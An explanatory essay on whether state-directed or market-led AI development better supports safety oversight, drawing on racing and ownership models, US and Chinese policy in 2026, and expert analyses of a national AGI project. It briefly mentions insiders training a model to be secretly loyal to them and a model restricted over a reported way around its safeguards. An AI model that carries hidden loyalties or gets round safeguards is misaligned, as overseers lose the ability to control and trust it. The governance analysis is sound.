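# Does State-Directed or Market-Led AI Development Better Support Safety Oversight?

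## What is being compared and how oversight can be judged

In state-directed AI development, a government owns the project, sets its goals or decides what may proceed. In market-led development, private companies choose what to build and compete for customers and investment, whether or not a government regulates them. Either arrangement can produce frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some of these models could do serious harm, for instance by helping attackers break into computer networks or design biological weapons. AI governance researchers disagree about which arrangement makes such models easier to oversee. In this debate, an overseer is a body outside the development team that examines a model and can demand changes or stop it.

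The question became an active policy issue in the United States during 2026. In June, President Donald Trump said that the federal government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). By early July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a 5 percent government stake in each leading AI company, as Moon reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Ackerman (2026) goes much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing for taking it out of the hands of its wealthy owners. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that every major technological revolution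 brings calls for central management in the name of safety.

### Four meanings of "centralized"

Much of this debate conflates four things that can vary separately: who owns the developer, who sets its goals, how many projects there are, and whether the overseer is independent of the developer.

A government can own part of an AI developer without directing it. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes that governments hold small, non-voting stakes through a fund that no regulator or purchasing ministry controls. Governments can also direct AI development without owning any developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the executive control the distribution of materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defence contracts. On a literal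 reading, the government could use it to monopolize the computing power needed for frontier training, and so stop everyone outside its own project without buying a single company. Whether that would work without Congress or the courts is contested.

The number of projects is a separate question from whether the state directs them. A single project is one organisation, public or private, that does all of a country's or alliance's frontier development. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that heavy government involvement need not produce a single project, since governments can also work with several firms through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. *AGI* stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across all or nearly all mental work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question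 whether an American national project would contain several distinct projects or one very large one. The answer would affect race dynamics, the pressure on a developer to cut precautions because a rival may finish first. This pressure can arise between two government laboratories, while a private company with a domestic monopoly would face it only from foreign developers.

Independence is the dimension that affects oversight most directly, and public ownership can weaken that independence. Kalash warns that a state with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, and that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firewalls between those roles. Private ownership creates a similar problem when a company chooses and pays its auditor.

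The table places five kinds of developer on these dimensions. The entries describe typical cases, and real organisations will often sit between two rows.

| Developer | Owner | Who sets the goals | Number of projects | Independence of the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | The state | The state | One or a few | Low if one ministry both runs and checks the work; higher if a separate agency can stop it |
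| Defence contractor | Private shareholders | The state, as customer | One or several, depending on the contracts | Mixed: the buyer inspects the product and also wants it delivered |
| Regulated private company | Private shareholders | The company, within legal limits | Several | High if the regulator has its own experts, access and legal powers |
| Unregulated private company | Private shareholders | The company | Several | Low: only reviewers whom the company invites |
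| Chinese private company that needs approval to launch | Mostly private, often with state investors | The company, under state priorities | Many | Mixed: the regulator stands outside the company but inside a party-state that also promotes the industry |

The regulated company and the Chinese company look alike on the first three dimensions. They differ in the regulator's position within its own government and in what the regulator looks for. A finding about government laboratories therefore applies poorly to China, where few leading developers are government laboratories.

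### Four tests of oversight

Good oversight requires more than appointing an official. Four tests cover most of what writers on the subject ask for, and each applies to both public and private developers.

Information flow is the movement of facts about hazards from the people who know them to an overseer. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a government-run project, without taking a position on whether there should be one, and notes that technical teams will see a new danger first. She would require them to report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model shows a capability on a predetermined list. Her precedent for urgent reports is CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the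 White House from nine and a half hours to under one. That counts as a pass on information flow, whereas a developer fails if it describes a model to the overseer once and then replaces it with a much stronger version under the same name.

The capacity to pause is the legal, technical and political ability to stop a model's training, release, internal use or continued service. A project would pass this test if both its leaders and its technical staff could trigger an emergency halt, and if no new stage of development began until the team had made a positive case that it was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends both measures. An open-weight model fails the test for continued service once it is released, because anyone can download its trained parameters and no regulator can recall the copies.

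Whistleblowing is an insider's report of danger or wrongdoing to someone outside the normal chain of command. A whistleblowing arrangement passes if an engineer who believes a safety test was rigged can report it, through a representative who hides her identity, to a body that has to resolve it. It fails if the hotline leads back to the manager she is complaining about. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the law protect not only reports of a "substantial and specific danger" but also reports based on a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This change would most help an engineer who has seen worrying signs but cannot yet prove anything.

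Transparency means disclosure to the public rather than to a government. A developer meets this standard if it publishes its test methods and its bad results, but not if it publishes only a statement that it tested the model thoroughly.

An arrangement can do well on one test at the expense of another. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers may give the government access to a model 30 days before release, with classified testing and confidentiality protections, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Officials could learn a great deal this way while the public learned nothing. The secrecy has a purpose, since a company will probably show more to an official who cannot pass it to a competitor, and a published account of a dangerous capability may help someone use it. But outsiders then cannot check whether the officials acted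 on what they saw. Classification also makes whistleblowing riskier, because an insider who goes to the press may face prosecution. And a developer has a reason to keep bad news vague if the overseer can stop its model. There is no agreed way to weigh these tests against each other, so a claim that one arrangement "supports oversight" needs to specify which test it passes.

### Who builds frontier AI in China and the United States

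Regulatory records suggest that Chinese AI is less of a government programme than is commonly thought. Companies in China must file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering them to the public. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 of these records, running to November 2025, and describes a free-for-all in which private companies have dominated both the development and the deployment of models since 2023. State-owned firms and public bodies also file, but they play secondary roles. China Mobile had three models, China Telecom five and the IT group Inspur seven, while many of the other public entries were narrow tools such as hospital assistants and a civil-engineering model from Tongji University. Five provinces account for over 80 percent of the activity. Local governments there compete for AI firms with cash, and one Shanghai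 district raised its reward for model filings from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

These counts need some care because the subsidies give firms a reason to file models of little importance, and a bank's chatbot counts as much as DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers. Qian's datasets also leave out military work and models that companies use only internally. The conclusion that the private sector leads at the frontier still holds, because the main developers Qian names (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot) are private or listed companies. Two startups, MiniMax and Z.ai, have listed on the stock market in Hong Kong.

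Filing records do not show who pays, however, and the state is far more prominent in funding. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the committed capital that the data firm Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, as Chen reported in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026). DeepSeek shows that state money and private control can coexist. Powerful state-backed institutions joined its funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control by leading the round himself, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main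 AI conference, found that companies planning to expand abroad often resist government requests for equity, because state ownership can count against them in foreign markets.

How the Chinese state uses its gatekeeping power is a separate question. Graylin reports that regulators still concentrate on information security and political content, and that frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Triolo, writing in the same collection, is more hopeful and sees a network of capable safety institutions forming. His leading example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also shows how the roles of overseer and developer can blur. It has perhaps the country's best technical means of evaluating frontier models, but it is also a government-supported institute that develops such models and operates commercially. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to other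 companies' models before release.

America's frontier AI developers are private companies, with increasing government involvement. On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In December, the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force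 that negotiated these dates. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The US government has also intervened more forcefully, temporarily restricting access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026 over a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review says officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and developers improvised the decision together, and concludes that the contest is now more about who has the authority to release a model than who owns it. It calls the American trend "soft nationalization" and the Chinese system "state steering". On this reading, the two countries differ more in how early and by what legal route the state can intervene than in who builds the technology.

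### Drawing conclusions from two cases

A simple comparison of Chinese and American safety records cannot isolate the effect of how each country organises AI development, because there are only two large cases and they differ in many other ways. China is a one-party state, and its developers work with less computing power. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Information about developers and regulators is also much harder to get in China than in the United States, though American agencies keep secrets too, and many details of the Fable 5 restriction remain classified or disputed. If China reported fewer dangerous incidents, the cause might be strict gatekeeping, weaker models or unreported incidents.

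The cases also affect each other. Several people at Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip controls leave them with less computing power for safety testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but if the claim is even partly right, a weakness in Chinese testing would be partly a result of American policy. The Cairo Review also argues that each government sees the other's moves toward control as preparation for military use, which gives both a reason to tighten control further.

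It is also difficult to treat each arrangement as one thing. Forethought judges that the gap between good and bad versions of a single project, or of several competing ones, matters much more than the choice between one project and several. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, but if it is correct, we can learn little about a well-designed government project from a badly designed one, and the same is true of private companies.

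Other kinds of evidence can avoid parts of this problem. Formal models let a researcher change the number of competitors or the owner's aims while holding everything else fixed, though the results depend on the models' assumptions. Expert analyses can examine the design of a single government project that nobody has yet built. Other hazardous industries have many public and private operators under the same rules, which AI lacks, so their statistics can help separate the effects of ownership and regulation. The histories of nuclear and defence programmes show over decades what happens when one organisation both builds a dangerous technology and checks it, but historians tend to write about the programmes that went wrong.

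Evidence from AI itself bears more directly on the question, but there is less of it. Studies of the Chinese registry can show what the CAC asks for and what companies hand over. American records show the same for developers' dealings with the US government, while ratings of companies' promises mainly measure what the public can see. Cases in which someone stopped or delayed a model are direct tests of the capacity to pause, but there are few of them. The hardest gap to close is in research on whistleblowing, because researchers can count the people who spoke up but have no good way to count those who stayed quiet.

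## Formal models of racing and of public and private ownership

Two kinds of mathematical model are relevant to the choice between state-directed and market-led development. Racing models vary how many developers compete and how badly each wants to beat the others. Ownership models compare a government that runs a service itself with one that pays a private contractor to run it.

### A race in which precaution costs speed

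*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

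A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, but regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster when *e* = 1. The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is small, skimping on safety can easily decide the race.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the leading team's advantage in capability over the second team. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without letting the second team overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied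 by the value of a rival's success. The second team is indifferent when

*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

If the leader's safety level were above Δ/*e*, the second team would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Its precautions rise from almost none to full as its lead grows and hostility between the teams falls.

With full enmity (*e* = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. On average, *n* random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 pieces of equal length, so the expected lead is 1/(*n* + 1) and the expected risk of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1).

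If five domestic firms and one foreign rival race, there are six teams and the risk is 6/7, or 86 percent. Merging the five firms leaves two teams and lowers the risk to 2/3, or 67 percent. Most of the risk remains because the merged project still races the foreign team. In this calculation, the merged project has a single random capability, like any other team. If it instead kept the best of its five members' capabilities, the expected lead would be 8/21 and the risk about 62 percent.

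Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. If *e* is 0.5 instead of 1, the risk in the same model is 72 percent with six teams and 42 percent with two. But if the merger turns a commercial rivalry into a contest between governments and raises *e* from 0.5 to 1, the risk falls only to 67 percent, instead of 42. This could happen if, as the Cairo Review argues, each government reads the other's moves toward control as military preparation.

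The formula applies only to two or more teams. A lone team has no competitor, so precautions cannot make it lose, and it picks *s* = 1 and never causes a disaster. That result follows entirely from the model's set-up, which leaves out budgets, deadlines, engineers who misjudge hazards and ministers who want early demonstrations. The drop from 67 percent to zero when the last two teams merge is therefore the least trustworthy number in the model, and it is the one an argument for a single worldwide project would most depend on. The model also has no variable for ownership, so six government laboratories with these preferences would race exactly as six companies do.

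### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information can raise the risk of disaster. When two teams are fully hostile and μ is 2, so that skill counts for more, the risk is zero if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33 percent, and if both know everything it is 42 percent. For a team that knows nobody's capability, giving up a little safety raises its chance of winning by no more than it raises the chance of disaster, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a much stronger reason to do so. Complete ignorance is the safest case throughout the model, although public information can be safer than private when both enmity and μ are low.

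Private information also creates an exception to the case for merging teams. When μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and they seldom win against many rivals.

Later models have weakened the information result. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which a higher score improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, so public information is usually less risky than private information. The 2013 model describes the extreme case in which the higher score always wins.

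*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, whereas each team in the 2013 model chooses only once. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it. If the risk is high, only restraint is stable, and in between either can persist. Restraint depends on each firm being able to see and respond to the other's progress. When firms can hide a model until they deploy it, one can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes abandoning restraint more attractive.

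All of this concerns what developers know about each other. An overseer that learns about hazards and keeps that information confidential would not trigger the effect Armstrong and colleagues describe. It could even give the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model the assurance they need, by confirming to each developer that the others were keeping to an agreed pace.

### How many developers, and under what rule

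In models from 2026, as in the older one, more competitors generally mean more danger, but the newer models also include policies that reduce the danger without a merger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable, and a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory.

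| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model so that three laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The comparison between rows is more informative than the individual figures. Going from three competitors to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while binding all three to a common research share lowers it by 69 points. Gan sets that share at the level that maximizes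 the laboratories' joint payoff, so the rule does not require a public-spirited regulator. A weaker rule, which is allowed to delay the finish by at most a year, lowers the risk only to 47 percent.

Under the common rule, one more month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory racing two others requires a reduction of 8.3 points. The gap is large because the laboratory bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and it also risks losing the commercial prize if it delays. In Gan's calibration, the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

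Partial measures reduce the risk much less in this model. If a regulator made every laboratory spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the laboratories would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall to 54 percent. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to have a similar weakness, since it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Laboratories would also break a voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace, because each would gain by doing so.

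The models differ on whether one developer's caution leads others to slow down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is large compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

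Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also give state-directed development a role that the 2013 model cannot represent. A government project that put safety before speed could make its private competitors more cautious, but only in some environments. This effect depends on the project's aim, and a government laboratory ordered to win would presumably make competitors less cautious.

Giving the firms that remain after a merger more resources has mixed effects on safety. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a few large firms earning monopoly profits could afford to build more powerful models sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that richer firms reach AGI sooner, but find that whether extra resources raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Extra resources make firms safer when there are fewer than a critical number of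 them, because each then expects to gain from reaching AGI. Above that number, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them too. Extra resources then make the outcome more dangerous.

### What changes when the government owns the facility

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask in *The Proper Scope of Government* when a government should provide a service itself, using prisons as their main example. A contract can specify how many meals a prison serves, but it cannot anticipate every situation in which a guard might use force. The prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

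The prison manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves *c*(*e*) but damages quality by *b*(*e*), while improvement adds β(*i*), net of its cost. The government can see the damage but could not prove it in court, so no contract can forbid it.

A private prison contractor can cut costs without permission. He keeps all the savings, while the government bears any loss of quality. If he finds a way to improve the prison, he earns nothing until the government agrees to pay for it, and the two then split the gain equally. He therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

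A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change. An official who cares about quality will weigh the damage against the saving, so the manager gains nothing by proposing a harmful cut. But he also has to share any gain, and the government can carry out part of his idea with somebody else in his job. If λ is the fraction of the gain that depends on him personally, he receives λ/2 of it. His incentives to economize and to improve are both weak. In each case the manager stops when a little more effort would bring him exactly what it costs:

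| Who decides | Cost-cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 | β′(*i*) = 1 |
| Private contractor | *c*′(*e*) = 1 | β′(*i*)/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(*i*) = 1 |

The argument for public provision rests on the absence of the quality damage *b* from the contractor's condition. For example, let *c*(*e*) = 4√*e*, β(*i*) = 4√*i* and λ = 1/2, and let the damage be a fixed fraction of the saving. If that fraction is a quarter, the net benefit is 5 under private provision and 2.7 under public provision. If it is three quarters, the net benefits are 1 and 1.9. Public provision is better when the damage exceeds about 63 percent of the saving.

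Private ownership is generally better when cutting costs does little damage to quality, or when there are few costs to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Public ownership is generally better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements matter little or public employees are about as motivated as private contractors to make them. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues assign refuse collection and weapons procurement to private firms. They include weapons because a buyer can write performance requirements for them and innovation is very important. They keep the armed forces public because a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, whereas with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late.

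One of their cases illustrates the mechanism. In 1995 a riot broke out at a New Jersey detention centre that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages, and the contract turned out to allow it to hire former warehouse guards. The company also told its guards not to share information with the government officials on site. Here the contractor's incentive to save money harmed both the service and the flow of information to the overseer, though a single failure cannot show that private prisons are worse.

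### Safety work that outsiders cannot verify

Hart and colleagues do not discuss AI, so applying their model to frontier developers is an inference. It seems reasonable, because much safety work has the property they describe. A regulator can check whether a developer ran a named test before release, but will struggle to check how hard the testers tried to bring out a dangerous capability or whether engineers followed up an ambiguous warning sign. A private developer can save money and time on these hard-to-check tasks without breaking a rule.

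The model assumes that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the saving, which may not hold for AI. Skipping a month of testing might save a company millions and expose other people to far greater losses. A public-spirited official would refuse every such cut, which strengthens the argument for public control. But researchers still have to invent better ways to test and control frontier AI systems, and in the model, public managers put too little effort into such innovation. Hart and colleagues find the same combination of large possible damage and a large need for innovation in health care, where they reach no simple verdict.

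The argument for public ownership also assumes that the official is benevolent. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption and argue that corrupt politicians privatize too much, while politicians who reward supporters with public jobs privatize too little. If a government's leaders want a model before a rival state has one, public ownership removes the profit motive but not the pressure to race, and the official who must approve a cut in testing will have the same reason to approve it that a company would have.

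The need for someone else's approval protects quality in the public case, and a government can require that approval without owning the developer. Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract. Fixed rules would therefore leave the same gaps as a prison contract does. A regulator that could refuse a release for reasons not written down in advance would have some of the control that the model gives to an owner.

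Customers might also enforce safety. In the ownership model, private supply reaches the ideal outcome if buyers can judge quality and switch freely between competing suppliers. Hart and colleagues find this plausible for schools but doubt it for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition need not reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. A company that buys a coding assistant will notice if it deletes files, and the assistant's developer will lose business. The company cannot tell whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, and most of the victims would be other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed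 or hard to trace. Competition is therefore likely to reward everyday reliability much more than protection against catastrophe.

### When the racers are states

A country that regulates AI or runs its own national project still faces foreign rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom at home but that this is much harder beyond a state's borders. Critics of American regulation already cite the danger of falling behind. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that trailing competitors are the dangerous ones. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development over an uncertain number of rounds, and falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe option. They were individuals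 playing a simple game, so the result is weak evidence of how a ministry or a company board would behave.

Formal models do not show that a race between governments is inevitable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that restraint is stable when the hazard is high enough. Restraint also requires governments to believe that the hazard is high, because leaders who think it is low will behave as they do in the low-hazard case.

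It is unclear whether two states are racing now. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. If they are right, Washington has more to gain from keeping *e* low than from reducing *n*, and announcing a national project as a bid for victory would make the remaining rival more dangerous.

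## Expert analyses of a single government AI project

No government has publicly merged its country's frontier AI development into a single state project, so experts who write about such a project have no track record to examine. They judge a proposed design, using structured argument and in some cases interviews. They can consider things that formal models leave out, such as who would have authority to order a halt and whether an engineer's warning would reach that person. Several call their own conclusions tentative.

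### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials will come to see superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) as a decisive military technology. He calls this claim descriptive but also argues that a government project is the only sane option. He has doubts about the government's competence and does not insist on literal nationalization. He expects something closer to a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

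The prediction is open to dispute. Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's claims about how soon AGI will arrive rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Forethought doubts that a merger is inevitable even if AGI is close. If AGI brings in more than double what it cost to train, a second project can enter the market and still cover its costs. Antitrust law also works against monopolies. In September 2026 the White House chose a voluntary accord with the industry instead, though the period Aschenbrenner named has not yet ended.

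Later advocates have narrowed the government's role. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists interviewed, some of them in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit officials to supervising at a high level and closely monitoring security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. They quote their sources anonymously and have redacted parts of the report, so readers cannot check much of this evidence.

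The debate continued in 2026 with somewhat different arguments. Ackerman's call for nationalization is based on distrust of the companies' owners, so it does not depend on beating China. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy fails in ways that matter for oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but data centre inspectors would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from forbidden ones.

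### Security against theft

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project, because a private company probably cannot protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) against a determined Chinese effort to steal them. Theft matters for oversight because nobody can pause a stolen copy of a model. Protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure facilities, and physical defence of the data centres. Harris and Harris go further, judging that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories already.

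Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them. But it would also be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and with greater effort. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could instead defend several companies, or require them to meet a high security standard. Forethought concludes that centralization is more likely to keep models from less capable thieves than from China, but notes that its authors are not security experts.

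The security argument therefore supports government help more clearly than government ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop theft by determined states without such help. Harris and Harris recognize that tight security also weakens oversight, because fewer people can object to major decisions when a project shares them with few people.

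### Racing and the ability to slow down

The second and third parts of Aschenbrenner's case concern speed. Commercial competition could push every company to rush through the most dangerous period. If the United States had a lead over China, it might want to use some of that lead to work on safety, but competing companies would have to coordinate to do so. A single project could delay its next training run by three months if the safety measurements looked ambiguous. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could achieve the same result, because he expects the situation to change every week.

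Forethought thinks a merger would reduce domestic racing by less than this suggests. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation can restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety when companies scrutinize each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. Forethought itself offers the best reply, which is that good regulation is hard to write in such a young field and may well fail without a central project. Much would depend on that regulation working, since in Gan's model a common limit on research reduced risk far more than removing a competitor did.

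The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power might speed up American development and widen the American lead, leaving more time for a pause later. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China could respond by centralizing its own development or by trying to slow the American project, for example with a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

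Even a project with a large lead might not pause. Forethought worries that stopping at the crucial time would be politically harder for a government that founded its project to beat China. In Aschenbrenner's own example, the project's leaders are considering the three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Harris and Harris want the project to be able to halt after a serious security breach, or if the evidence suggests that controlling a superintelligence will be too difficult, but they also want it to keep a substantial lead and actively delay Chinese progress. An official who had defended the project to Congress as a way to stay ahead of China would find it awkward to announce a halt.

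Pausing could thus be legally and technically easier for a single project than for several companies, but politically harder. The political disadvantage is a matter of degree, since companies and their regulators also hear that any delay will help China.

### Democratic authority and outside experts

Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, he writes, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials, because the Manhattan Project's leaders kept it secret even from the vice president.

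Forethought expects those restraints to weaken if the government and the only developer become closely integrated. A single project would have more resources than any company has now, and no domestic rival with similar systems. Fewer people outside it would have both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. If there were several developers and a few insiders at one of them trained a model to be secretly loyal to them, experts at another company might find the evidence and would have a commercial reason to publish it. A single project would also be under no commercial pressure to sell its best models, so outsiders might never get to test them.

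This is probably Forethought's most important point about oversight, though it has limits. Rivals can usually examine only what a company releases, and some of the worst risks may come from models it uses internally. Competition also hasn't guaranteed that the government is well informed. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people in laboratories and government that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. They recommend that overseers talk directly and constantly to technical researchers, with a legal duty to report problems and protection for whistleblowers. They want these direct channels even if the government never starts a national project.

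Aschenbrenner answers the worry about concentrated power by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which societies do not control by giving several companies their own arsenals. Forethought replies that the checks inside a single project would be policies, which a very powerful project could later ignore, while separate companies limit each other's power without a policy to maintain. It says it has seen no plan for a single project whose safeguards are nearly robust enough.

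The Forethought paper tentatively concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That conclusion depends partly on how likely different disasters are. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many estimates. Someone who thought that risk was much higher, and expected centralization to reduce it, could accept most of the analysis and reach the opposite conclusion. The paper also suggests a compromise in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable models.

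### The dual veto of company and government

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AGI development in one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. The companies would follow rules set by their host government, which would promise not to seize them. The government could still block a dangerous product, or halt work on more advanced models until the developer met safety standards. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

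He argues that this arrangement creates a kind of dual veto. The government can block the release of a model if its testers object, and the company can refuse to let officials use a model in a way it considers unsafe. A government laboratory has only the first of these protections, and only if the official who objects is independent of those who want the model.

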